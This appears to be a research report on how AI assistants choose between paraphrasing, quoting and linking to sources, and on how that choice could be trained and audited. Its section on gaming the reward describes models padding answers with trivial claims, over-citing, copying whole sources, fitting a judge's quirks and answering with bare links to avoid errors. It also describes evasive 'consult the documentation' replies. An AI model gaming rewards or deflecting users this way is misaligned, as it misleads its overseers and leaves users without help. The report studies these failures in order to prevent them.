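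### Recommended responses to eight kinds of request

These recommendations are judgements based on the model and the evidence so far, not tested rules.

#### A statute or contract clause

When the exact wording of a source determines what people have to do, the assistant should quote the relevant words, explain them and link to the passage. For example, a lease might require "not less than two months' notice in writing, ending on the last day of a calendar month". A tenant who reads only the paraphrase "you need to give two months' notice" might give written notice on 10 March and plan to stop paying rent on 10 May, but would owe rent until 31 May.

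Worledge and colleagues recommend extracts or quotations for lawyers, and a close rewording for members of the public who need a legal document in simpler language. An assistant can serve either reader by showing the quotation and the rewording together. But an exact quotation of a clause from a lease can look more complete than it is, because another clause may define "notice" differently or a later law may override the lease. The assistant should also quote any definition the clause depends on and give the date of the version it used.

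#### A medicine dose

Here the assistant should first ask for any missing fact that could change the dose, then quote the label's full sentence and apply it to the user. For the leaflet, it should ask about the user's kidney function and how many days they have already taken the tablets.

Someone in pain may not want to answer questions, and may guess if the assistant keeps asking them. It is reasonable to ask one short question, but not a long series. When the safe answer is the same for everyone, the assistant should give it immediately. It should tell the person on OxyContin "don't drink tonight" before quoting the label. If the assistant can't find a reliable label, it should say so and refer the user to a pharmacist.

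#### A breaking news story

A short paraphrase works best if it attributes each claim and gives the time of the report, as in "At 2.20 p.m. the police said that two people had died." The assistant should also link to live coverage, because a news site can correct its page while the chat answer stays the same. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* treats citations as the minimum for news, so that users can consider the source.

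Attribution and times make the answer slower to read, which matters to someone who smells smoke. If the authorities have issued an evacuation order, the assistant should quote it first, then give the background.

#### A disputed scientific finding

The assistant should paraphrase the main positions in a research dispute, say who holds them and include each study's limits, such as which people it covered. It should quote a conclusion if the dispute depends on its wording. Most people couldn't tell from a bare list of papers which ones matter.

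Metzler and colleagues wanted answers on controversial subjects to cover both sides fairly. Shah and Bender object that covering both sides doesn't tell the user how much support each has, and can make a fringe idea look respectable. The assistant therefore also has to describe the balance of evidence. The user is least able to check this part of the answer, and no quotation can show whether it is right. A link to a recent systematic review, which weighs all the studies on a question, at least gives the user an assessment other than the assistant's.

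#### A long manual

A user whose dishwasher won't drain wants the four steps that apply to their machine, not an 80-page manual. The assistant should paraphrase the steps, link to the section they come from, and quote any safety warnings and exact settings. Paraphrasing is fairly safe here because the user will usually find out quickly if a step is wrong, which means v is high in the model.

However, a user who follows a wrong instruction to reset a phone may not notice the mistake until every photo on it is gone. For steps that can't be undone, the assistant should quote the manual before the user acts. An answer assembled from several chapters also needs more care, since people in an experiment by Irons and colleagues judged complex answers more accurately when they had the full article than when they had an AI explanation.

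#### A poem

When a user asks for a poem, the assistant should quote it if it is out of copyright and otherwise link to an authorised copy. A paraphrase of Keats's "Ode to a Nightingale" would keep the subject and lose nearly everything else. Broder and McAfee point out that the time people spend searching for entertainment is not necessarily a loss to them, so c may be zero or negative for a poem.

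When a student asks what a difficult stanza means, the most useful response is to quote the lines with a plain paraphrase beside them. A developer's limits on quotation may prevent this for modern poems. In that case, the assistant can explain the stanza without reproducing it and ask the student to keep the poem open.

#### A source the user cannot read

If the document is in a language the user doesn't know, or is too technical for them, r is close to zero and a pointer is almost worthless. The assistant should translate or paraphrase the document in full, without dropping conditions to save space.

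But v is also close to zero. The assistant should therefore show the original sentence next to the translation of any date, amount or demand, so that a friend or an interpreter can check it. For something as serious as a letter from an immigration office, it should also recommend that the user ask for such a check.

#### A user who asks only for the link

When a user asks for a link, the assistant should give it with a few words to identify the page, rather than a three-paragraph summary the user didn't ask for. The user may know the subject well, want to judge the source without someone else's interpretation, or need the address for a footnote.

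A bare link makes it easy for someone to rely on a bad page. If the assistant knows that a journal has retracted the linked paper or that a newer version of the linked form exists, it should say so in one sentence.

### Links used to avoid helping

An assistant can also send people to sources too often. Shah and Bender discuss the reply "Here, let me google that for you", which people use to mock a question that a quick search would answer. They think it fits a question such as "How tall is Mt. Fuji?" but would be strange to say to someone who has hiked Mount Adams and asks how to prepare for Mount Fuji.

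Telling the user to look it up is the wrong reply for an assistant, both to someone who asks the height of a mountain and to a hiker choosing between two climbs. A person who refuses to look something up saves their own time, but an assistant can find the height in seconds. The hiker needs more help, including a comparison of the two climbs and perhaps a question about the time of year.

Evasive pointers to a source are often hard to recognize. An assistant may link to a company's home page even though it has already found the right paragraph, or tell the user to "consult the documentation" without naming the document. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, notes that checking a suggested source may still take the user substantial effort. It also distinguishes phrases such as "research shows" from a source the user can open.

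Developers have a reason to tolerate assistants that send users to a link even though some users give up. An assistant that only gives a link can't misquote the source, and if the user misreads the page, the mistake looks like the user's own. The harm to users who give up is much harder to see because they rarely report it.

The assistant should still refer the user elsewhere when it has no reliable source or when the user needs a person to examine or represent them. It should give that reason and pass on whatever it does know. Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks whether they can keep a cat. A useful reply would quote the clause on pets, explain that it requires the landlord's written permission, and suggest legal advice if the landlord refuses. Replying only "Please check your lease or speak to a lawyer" would not help, since the tenant has just supplied the lease.

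## How could an assistant be trained to choose well?

When a tenant gives an assistant a lease and it tells them to "speak to a lawyer", it may have learned in training that such replies score well. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to score higher with the reward model, so the assistant learns whatever the raters reward, including things they reward by mistake.

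### What people's votes reward

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where people asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed assistants that could search the web, and voted for the better one. The researchers collected about 12,650 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025. People tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations.

The researchers then had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations. They estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning votes, on a scale where zero means no relationship. The estimates were 0.29 for citations that supported the text and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the text had no significant effect. A reward model trained on these votes would therefore give higher scores to responses with more citations, but would score relevant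 citations almost the same as irrelevant ones.

This does not prove that irrelevant citations made people prefer an answer. Miroyan and colleagues say their analysis shows only correlations, and answers with many citations are probably also longer and more detailed. But people could vote without opening the cited pages, and few people open them in ordinary use.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

The first systems of this kind relied on human ratings but made the evidence easier to see. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) learned from human demonstrations to send several queries to a search engine, collect short quotations and write an answer that linked to them. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a DeepMind model called GopherCite to show the quotation itself:

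1. The system sends the question to Google and gives the model text from the top results.
2. The model writes a claim, then a page title and a word-for-word quotation from that page.
3. Raters judge whether the claim is a plausible reply and whether the quotation is enough to convince them that all of it is true. They also choose between pairs of answers.
4. The researchers train the model on answers that passed both tests, and train a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs.
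5. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, or writes many answers and shows the one with the highest score, or both.

The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported. Each figure comes from about 120 questions and has a margin of error of six to eight points.

| Method | Short factual questions | Questions asking for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training on good examples | 50% | 36% |
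| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 61% | 46% |
| Good examples, best of many answers | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of many answers | 75% | 67% |

Picking the best of many answers helped more than reinforcement learning did, though it takes more computing power for every question.

GopherCite did no better on a test of truthfulness, because a quotation can support a false claim. Menick and colleagues gave the reward model only the quotation, not the rest of the page, so that it would evaluate the same material as a user. As a result, it could not penalise a quotation for omitting a condition in the next sentence. Raters who compared GopherCite's answers with human ones also often chose based on structure rather than content.

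### Rewards from a verifier

A verifier can open every cited passage, but most voters won't. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) found that rewarding each quality separately worked better than using one overall score. Citation recall and precision rose, and answers were at least as correct.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used a reward of this type to train a small open model that searches and writes long reports. For each claim, a language model gives two scores:

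- *r* is 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they do not.
- *p* is 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 if they are not.

The claim's score is 2*rp*/(*r* + *p*), which is high only if both *r* and *p* are high. The reward is 0.6 times the average claim score, plus 0.4 times the share of citations that point to a passage the model retrieved.

Reinforcement learning with this and other rewards raised citation precision from 65% to 91% and recall from 52% to 72% on a test about scientific literature. The citation reward may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers switched it off after 650 training steps because it had stopped helping. In a side experiment, a copy of the model that kept the reward for another 650 steps did no better overall than one without it. But citation quality later fell in the main run, and they switched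 the reward back on for the final 650 steps.

A verifier of this kind can easily miss an omission. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses the same formula and tells its judge to rate a statement "fully supported" if most of its information is in the passage. By that standard, "Two a day is fine" with a link to the leaflet could earn the maximum reward despite omitting the kidney condition, because the judge checks only the words in the answer.

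### Deleting the cited passage

A model can also test its own citations without a separate judge. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, start with an answer in which each statement cites numbered sentences from a document. They then measure how likely the model is to write the same statement in two situations: when it has only the cited sentences, and when it has everything except those sentences. The reward is

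ln [ P(statement | cited sentences only) ÷ P(statement | document without them) ]

If the model is 40 times as likely to write "up to two tablets a day" from the cited sentence alone as from the rest of the leaflet, the reward is ln 40, or about 3.7. If it instead cites an irrelevant sentence about storage, the statement is less likely from that sentence alone than from the rest of the leaflet, so the reward is negative.

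For each statement, the researchers sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised citation F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100. Training the model to prefer the better citations, using 2,000 documents and questions, gave 77.9 without sampling. Doing both gave 79.1. The answers were about as correct as before.

The method rewards citations that influence what the model writes, so it could reduce post-rationalisation, in which a model adds a source to an answer it already had. It works less well when the model learned the fact in training or the document states it twice. Deleting the cited sentence then has little effect on the answer, so a good citation may score no better than a bad one. The method also doesn't change the wording of the answer, so it could find the best citation for "Two a day is fine" without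 restoring the seven-day limit.

### Rubrics for research agents

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Unlike a check on citations, it can penalise an omission. For the leaflet, one item could be "states the seven-day limit".

A vague rubric item such as "discusses how long to take the tablets" would also accept an answer that gives the wrong limit. When Shao and colleagues had a model write rubrics from memory, 22% of the items specified a fact that the answer should contain, compared with more than half when the model could use search results. During training, their system also compares several answers to the same question and adds items for strengths and faults that the rubric had missed. The whole process raised the model's average score on four tests of long answers from 53.9 to 65.6, and the added items accounted for up to two points of that gain.

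Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, used rubrics to stop search agents from taking shortcuts. Each training question involves a chain of facts, but earlier methods rewarded only the final answer. Under the new reward, a wrong answer gets nothing. A correct answer gets 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how many of the facts the agent identifies, supports with cited pages and connects to the answer.

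Training an assistant only for correctness can make its evidence worse. On questions with about ten facts each, the model's cited pages supported 6.2 of the facts before reinforcement learning. Rewarding only correct answers reduced this to 5.3, while the new reward raised it to 6.6. When the models could run long searches, the new reward also improved accuracy by an average of six to eight points over the correctness-only reward.

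*Dr.Credit* (2026) lists several other research agents trained with rubrics, including one that also scores the intermediate stages of the research. Most of this work aims to improve reports. Zhang and colleagues also note that their rubrics depend on the structure of artificial questions. For a real question about a medicine, someone has to decide which conditions belong in the rubric.

### Copying a quotation by its position

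A model can change a source's words even when its task is to quote them. In an example from *RA-MTR* (2025), Llama 3 had to extract a quotation from a George Herbert poem but mixed in the phrase "sweet dewdrops" from the text it was meant to match. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) trained models to prefer answers that repeat text from sources such as Wikipedia. This increased quoting by up to 130%, but it does not guarantee that every quotation is exact.

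Software can guarantee it by copying the words itself:

1. The software splits the document into sentences and numbers them.
2. The model writes its answer and, where it wants a quotation, gives only a number, such as 14.
3. The software copies sentence 14 from the stored document into the answer.

The models in *SelfCite* already cite sentences by number, so a program could print those sentences beside each statement. The model would not type the quoted words, so it could not alter them. GopherCite also prevents altered quotations, by restricting the model to words that continue an exact passage from the page while it is writing a quotation. Without this restriction, the largest model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time after its first stage of training.

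An exact quotation can still fail to support the answer. Menick and colleagues restricted a model that had seen only a few examples to exact quotations, and raters found 21% of its answers plausible and supported. The figure was 42% when a simple program picked the sentences that best matched the answer, although that program also chose from eight attempts.

Missing context also remains a problem. Copying whole sentences prevents the model from stopping at "two tablets a day", but the model could still leave out a next sentence that halved the dose for people over 75. Measures of quoting may not detect even a cut in the middle of a sentence. Worledge and colleagues point out that *Verifiable by Design* measures quoting by matches of 25 characters. The words "take up to two tablets a day" are long enough to count as a match but include none of the leaflet's conditions.

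Finally, the model still writes the explanation. It could quote the leaflet's sentence exactly and then add "So two a day is fine for you", even though the user has mentioned kidney disease. A verifier therefore has to check the explanation against both the quotation and what the user has said.

### Training the choice itself

None of the systems above learns when to paraphrase, quote or give a link. GopherCite always produces a claim with a quotation, and the research agents always write an answer with citations.

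The closest thing to such a choice is GopherCite's option to reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score falls below a threshold. When it skipped 30% of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90% for factual questions and from 67% to 80% for explanations. But the threshold was the same for every question, regardless of how much harm a mistake could do.

Developers could train the choice in at least three ways, which they could also combine.

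**Written rules.** A developer could write rules such as "quote the label's dosing instructions before saying how they apply to the user" and have a judge model score answers against them. OpenAI uses its Model Spec to guide training. Rules are easy to inspect and correct, but they miss cases that nobody thought of.

Experts could label training examples by reading a request, the source and several possible responses, then marking the best response. If they didn't read the source, they might favour polish and citations, as other raters do. The examples should also include questions on the same subject with very different stakes, such as "What colour are the tablets?" and "How many can I take?" Otherwise the model may learn that every question about medicine needs a quotation.

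**Rewards that depend on the cost of error.** The model in the previous section can provide a threshold that changes with *L*, the loss from a misunderstanding. Instead of assuming a fixed error rate, let *q* be the chance that a paraphrase leaves the user with a correct understanding. The paraphrase is then better than the pointer when

*q* > (0.375 + 0.975*L*) ÷ (1 + *L*)

The assistant would need to be at least 68% sure of its paraphrase when *L* is 1, 92% sure when *L* is 10 and 95% sure when *L* is 20. It would have to estimate both numbers. A reward model's score is not a probability, so developers would have to check how often answers with a given score turn out to be right. Someone also has to set *L*. For medicines, a pharmacist is probably better placed to do that than a rater comparing two answers for style.

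### A worked reward

In this invented example, a user asks whether two tablets a day is fine, and the assistant produces three answers:

- **A:** "Yes, two a day is fine, and the tablets are gentle on the stomach." It links to the leaflet, a pharmacy page and a health blog, none of which mentions the stomach.
- **B:** "Yes, adults can take up to two a day, for no more than seven days." It links to the leaflet and the pharmacy page.
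- **C:** The leaflet's full sentence in quotation marks, then "So two a day is within the limit if your kidneys work normally, for a week at most." It links to the leaflet.

The first reward is a rater's fluency score out of 10 plus the number of citations. The second is the share of claims that the cited pages support, plus the share of the leaflet's three qualifiers (adults, normal kidney function and seven days) that the answer keeps.

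| Answer | Fluency | Citations | First reward | Claims supported | Qualifiers kept | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | **12** | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | **0.50** |
| B | 8 | 2 | **10** | All | 2 of 3 | **1.67** |
| C | 6 | 1 | **7** | All | 3 of 3 | **2.00** |

The ranking reverses. Training on the first reward would push the assistant towards A, and training on the second would push it towards C.

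Rewarding support alone would not be enough, because B and C would tie even though B could harm someone with kidney disease. The second reward separates them by only a third of a point because it weights all three qualifiers equally. Subtracting a further five points for omitting the kidney condition would lower B to −3.33 and A to −4.50, while C would stay at 2.00.

### How a model could game the reward

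A model in training may find ways to raise its score without giving better answers. The easiest way is to add trivial claims. If answer A also gave eight true facts from the leaflet, such as the colour of the tablets and the maker's address, its share of supported claims would rise from 50% to 90%, even though it would still contain the stomach claim.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found a similar problem in an experiment. Rewarding a model only for the share of its claims that were correct raised that share by 24.7 percentage points, but its answers beat the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for relevance kept most of the gain and raised the win rate to 54.4%.

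That solution does not always work. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tested a reward that included relevance and found that the factuality part far outweighed the relevance part. For every method that produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained true but irrelevant claims. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes counting a part of an answer as good only if it is both correct and necessary, then combining this with a rubric score. That would penalise an answer for including the maker's address, if the judge can tell which facts are necessary. An ingredient that looks trivial could be the most important word in the leaflet for a user with allergies.

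A model can also cite more than it needs to. Zhang and colleagues check each fact against all the cited pages together, so every extra page is another chance of finding support, and they therefore count at most 20 pages per answer. Chuang and colleagues saw this problem when they trained a model on their highest-scoring citations, which tended to be slightly longer than the rest. The model learned to cite more text, and precision on one set of questions fell from 78% to 63%. They then added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations so that the model couldn't use length to identify the preferred ones, and precision rose to 82%.

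An assistant can also score well on support by copying. If it pastes in the whole leaflet, it makes no unsupported claims and keeps every qualifier, but the user still has to find the answer. Shao and colleagues say their system can detect word-for-word copying during training and add a rubric item that penalises it. For the leaflet, the rubric could also require a direct answer that applies the limit to the user. The penalty should not cover all copying, or the assistant will learn to avoid useful quotations too.

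Models can also learn to write what a particular judge scores highly. The versions of DR Tulu with the highest rewards in training were not always the best on outside tests, and the researchers suspect this was partly because those tests used different judges. If the training judge doesn't mark down an answer that omits a time limit, its scores won't teach the assistant to include one.

The last trick is to send every user to a link. A bare link makes no claims, so a verifier finds nothing wrong with it, and a reward that only deducts points for errors will favour it. A reward based on the harm an error would do can have the same effect if developers set that value too high. With *L* at 10, the pointer scores higher than the paraphrase. That may be reasonable for a question about a medicine, but a developer who used the same value for every question would teach the assistant to answer "When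 did this film come out?" with a link. Developers therefore have to account for users who never open the link when they design the reward, and they should include plenty of training questions for which a one-line answer is best.

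## How could the behaviour be audited?

An audit has to test whether an assistant's answers match its sources, and whether it was right to paraphrase, quote or link in the first place. The 2026 audits of AI Overviews mainly tested the match with sources. A full audit could follow these steps:

1. Collect questions that people really ask, and label each with its topic and the harm a wrong answer could do.
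2. Put each question to the assistant, and save the answer and every cited page at the same time.
3. Split the answer into single claims.
4. Check each claim against the cited pages, usually with an automatic verifier.
5. Have people check a sample of the claims without seeing the verifier's verdicts.
6. Correct the results for the verifier's errors and report them by topic and stakes.

### Collecting questions and splitting answers

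Every source of questions has some bias. Trending searches contain few unusual questions, and benchmark questions can be much longer than ordinary searches. Questions that auditors write themselves could make an assistant look more consistent than it is. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 prompts to three assistants many times, and the answers varied less for prompts the researchers had written than for prompts from existing collections.

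Auditors need to save the cited pages straight away because pages change. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because weather sites had updated their forecasts before the researchers' software read them. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) detected such changes by storing a checksum, a short code that changes whenever the page's text does.

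An audit needs a separate category for pages that software cannot open. Agnoli and colleagues could not read roughly 12% of the cited pages, so they set aside any statement whose support might have been on one of them. Counting those statements as unsupported would have made Google look worse than the evidence justified.

Splitting an answer into claims also introduces errors. Xu and colleagues had two people check how their software split 100 AI Overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims it produced were faulty (98.3% precision), but it missed 273 facts (83.2% recall), so about one fact in six never reached the verifier. If the missed facts lacked support twice as often as the others, the overall share of unsupported claims would rise from 11% to about 13%.

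Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also detach a claim from its condition. "Two a day is fine if your kidneys work normally" might become "Two a day is fine" and "The limit depends on kidney function". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns that splitting a text can preserve its truth but change what readers infer from it. Agnoli and colleagues kept paragraphs and bullet points whole, but they counted each one as supported if at least half of its factual sentences were, so a paragraph with one correct sentence about the dose and one invented sentence about alcohol would pass.

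Reporting results by topic shows where an assistant fails, as long as each topic has enough examples. The beauty and fashion category in the Xu audit had only five AI Overviews, which is too few. Topic is also a poor guide to the stakes of a question. A tablet's colour and its maximum dose are both health questions, but a wrong answer about the dose is likely to do more harm. Auditors should label the stakes of each question before they see any answers, so that the results cannot influence the labels.

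### How reliable are the verifiers?

Xu and colleagues had people recheck 100 of the verifier's verdicts, and they agreed with 98. That figure overstates the verifier's accuracy on the whole audit because the sample contained 20 verdicts from each of five categories, while 85% of all claims were in one category, "clear" support. Weighting each category by its share of all claims gives an accuracy of 95.6%.

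Even this depends heavily on a single error among the 20 "clear" verdicts. With so few verdicts, the true error rate in that category could be from about 1% to 24%. Both of the verifier's errors overstated a claim's support. If 5% of the claims it accepted had no support, the share of unsupported claims would be about 15% instead of 11%. If people would only have moved those claims from "clear" to "vague" support, the share would still be 11%.

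Agnoli and colleagues used a different verifier, HallOumi, whose verdicts matched people's on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 mismatches, people judged the statement supported and HallOumi did not. One possible reason is that HallOumi processed long pages in pieces and accepted a sentence only if a single piece supported it. It could therefore reject a sentence that combined facts from the top and bottom of a page.

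The two scores do not show that one verifier is better, because the claims, the sampling and the definitions of support all differed. Agnoli's two coders also checked separate sets of statements, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed with each other.

People make mistakes in this task too. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) asked people and GPT-4o whether cited passages gave full, partial or no support to sentences from 45 systems. People and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time, or 72% when people saw GPT-4o's label first. The two conditions used different questions, so GPT-4o's influence may not explain the whole increase, but the risk of influence is a good reason to hide the verifier's verdict from human reviewers.

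An independent person reassessed 537 cases in which GPT-4o and the original human judges disagreed, and agreed more with GPT-4o. An audit should therefore have at least two people check each sampled claim and discuss any disagreement.

### Correcting for a verifier's errors

Auditors can estimate the true share of statements that are supported if they know a verifier's sensitivity (the share of supported statements it accepts) and specificity (the share of unsupported statements it rejects). In the check by Agnoli and colleagues, HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported (76.1%) and rejected 30 of the other 33 (90.9%).

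The observed rate combines correct and mistaken acceptances:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

HallOumi accepted 47.1% of the statements in the full audit, so the estimate is:

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 ÷ 0.670 = 56.7%

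As a check, if 567 of 1,000 statements have support, HallOumi would accept about 432 of those and, by mistake, about 39 of the other 433. The total of 471 matches the observed rate.

The corrected estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 45 to 69%, even though the audit covered 12,175 statements. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 statements that people checked. If HallOumi had wrongly accepted three more of the 33 unsupported statements, the corrected rate would have been 50%. Checking a few hundred more statements by hand would narrow the interval, while running the verifier on another 10,000 would barely change it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also proposes a way to divide the hand-checked sample between supported and unsupported statements to narrow the interval.

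The correction becomes unstable when the verifier is poor, because the number it divides by is then close to zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also found that this number can differ greatly between the models being tested. With one judge, it was 0.09 for a Gemma model's biology answers and 0.38 for a Qwen model's. Correcting both with the same error rates can make the worse model look better. Auditors who compare assistants therefore need a separate hand-checked sample for each one, at least until they have shown that the verifier's error rates are similar for all of them.

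When a verifier reports no errors, no correction helps. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that only independent human checks can then bound the true error rate.

### The reverse check for omissions

Checking an answer's claims one by one doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out. For example, "Two a day is fine, for no more than seven days" would score 100% even though it omits what the source says about kidneys.

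Asking a verifier whether anything is missing does not reliably catch omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on medical notes based on transcripts of consultations. They deleted a known fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then had AI judges score the flawed and intact versions. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when one had been deleted, where chance would give 50%.

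On single notes, one design that checked only for unsupported content flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission and 8.9% of the intact ones. Telling it to look for missing information too raised these figures to 40.3% and 31.8%, so much of the increase was false alarms. The correction formula could not reliably correct the results of either version, because it divides by the difference between the two rates, which was only about 0.01 or 0.09.

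Reversing the direction of the check worked better:

1. A model lists the important facts in the source without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to lose each of the others.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

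The reverse check caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of intact notes. A single prompt with similar instructions caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both missed most omissions. The test may also favour the reverse check, because the researchers built the test notes from similar lists of facts. But one of the paper's authors, a doctor who did not know which judge was which, sided with the reverse check on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge.

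Averaging the results hides omissions. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 makes little difference. An audit should therefore report the result for each critical qualifier separately.

An assistant's answer needs a shorter list than a medical note does. A reply about the dose can reasonably leave out how to store the tablets, so the auditor should list only the qualifiers that limit the passage the answer uses. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding omissions in hospital summaries, likewise separates whether a sentence matters from whether the summary covers it. For the answer above, the reverse check would give this result:

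| Qualifier in the leaflet | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults only | Critical unless the user is clearly an adult | No |
| Normal kidney function | Critical | No |
| No more than seven days | Critical | Yes |

Someone has to decide what is critical. Fox and colleagues found that two AI models agreed on severity only slightly more often than chance would predict, but graders agreed much better when they had written rules. For medicines, a pharmacist could write the rules.

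Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) suggest another method in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They change one fact in the source, such as "seven days" to "ten days", and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. The drop should be larger if the summary includes the fact. They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. Because the result also depends on the summary's wording, the method can only supplement a direct check.

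### Checking pointers

For a pointer, the auditor needs to test whether the link opens, leads to the right page and reaches the passage.

Software can test whether links open. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that 5 to 18% of web addresses from ten models and research agents did not work. It then checked each failed address against the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. If there is no copy, the model probably invented the address, though the archive does not hold every page. By this test, 3 to 13% of all the addresses were invented.

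A simple script can report working links as broken. In one part of the study, between 7% and 17% of addresses returned an error that often means a site is blocking automated visitors. Almost all of these pages opened in an ordinary browser.

The page has to support the answer, and Onweller and colleagues found that many on-topic pages did not. For a medicine, the auditor should check that the leaflet is current and is for the right product, strength and country. A page can also load normally but contain only the words "page not found".

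A passage link usually includes a few words of the target text in its address. Xu and colleagues collected these words from Google's links, and an auditor could search the page for them. If the publisher has since changed the sentence, the browser will open the page at the top. The auditor should also check that the passage contains the answer and that a user can read it without a subscription.

### A proposed test of the choice itself

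An answer can pass every check above and still be the wrong kind of response. The following test is a proposal, not an existing benchmark. It uses pairs of questions that differ in one factor, so a consistent change in the response is probably due to that factor.

| Factor | First version | Second version | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | "How long can I keep this plant food after mixing it?" | "How long can I keep this baby formula after mixing it?" | From a short paraphrase to the label's exact instruction with an explanation |
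| Need for exact wording | "Roughly what is the club's rule on guests?" | "I'm putting the club's rule on guests on a poster. What is it?" | From a paraphrase to a quotation |
| Reader's ability | "I'm a radiologist. What did this scan find?" | "I have no medical training. What did this scan find?" | From the report's own wording to a plain explanation beside it |
| Access to the source | "I have the council's report open. What are the plans for my street?" | "I can't open the council's report. What are the plans for my street?" | From a short answer with a page number to a full paraphrase |

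For the stakes pair, the auditor would supply two labels with identical storage instructions, one for baby formula and one for plant food. The assistant would answer each question ten times in separate conversations, and raters would record the type of response without knowing which version produced it. If the assistant quoted the label in nine of the ten answers about baby formula and three of the ten about plant food, the difference would be 60 percentage points.

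Some of that difference could be due to chance, so the test also needs control pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the user's name. Ten runs of one pair give a very rough estimate, and the auditor would need dozens of pairs for each factor.

An assistant that always quotes or always gives a link would score zero, because its response never changes. Experts should also judge whether each response is acceptable, because an assistant might change its response a lot but for the worse, such as by giving an exhausted parent only a link when the stakes are higher.

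Experts will sometimes disagree about the right response. They should write down what they expect before seeing any answers, and the auditor should drop pairs on which they cannot agree. The test should also include questions with less obvious clues, since few users say that they have no medical training.

If a model classifies the responses, its errors may differ between the two versions. In an example from *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer found a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two conditions. Correcting for the scorer's errors reduced it to 3.2 points, while a separate rater put it at 7.0. According to the paper, 48 checked answers per condition are too few for a precise correction.

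### Repeated runs and sample size

Repeating a question can change the answer as well as its sources. In July 2026, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues put each prompt to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times for each of two countries. All the prompts could be answered with a list. Two answers to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time.

When a question is repeated, the cited sites change more for some assistants than for others. Sielinski compared repeated answers to the same shopping and health queries. Of the sites cited in either of two answers, typically about 30% were cited in both for Gemini, 33 to 40% for OpenAI's search and 50% for Perplexity. Small changes in wording can also change the sources, so Martinez recommends varying the wording and date as well as repeating the question. Some questions may need more runs than others. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026),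 an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that results for smaller communities were much harder to reproduce.

Martinez describes seven or eight runs as a starting point and advises continuing until the estimate is precise enough for the decision. Eight runs are usually enough to find an assistant's most common first item when it has a clear lead. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that when two items were close, eight runs identified the more common one only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

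Rare errors are hard to find. If an assistant gives the wrong dose once in every 20 answers, ten runs of the same question have only a 40% chance of including a wrong answer. Auditors should therefore repeat high-stakes questions many more times than questions about film releases.

To estimate an average across many questions, it is usually better to add new questions than to repeat old ones. The number of independent claims needed for a 95% margin of error *E* is

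*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *E*²

where *p* is the expected share of unsupported claims. If *p* is 11% and the auditor wants a margin of three percentage points, *n* is 418.

Claims from the same answer are not independent, because one bad source can affect several of them. Xu and colleagues found about 13 claims per answer. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same answer, the auditor needs 1 + (13 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.2 times as many claims as if they were independent. That comes to 920 claims, or about 71 answers. To get the same precision for each of ten topics, the auditor would need about 710 answers.

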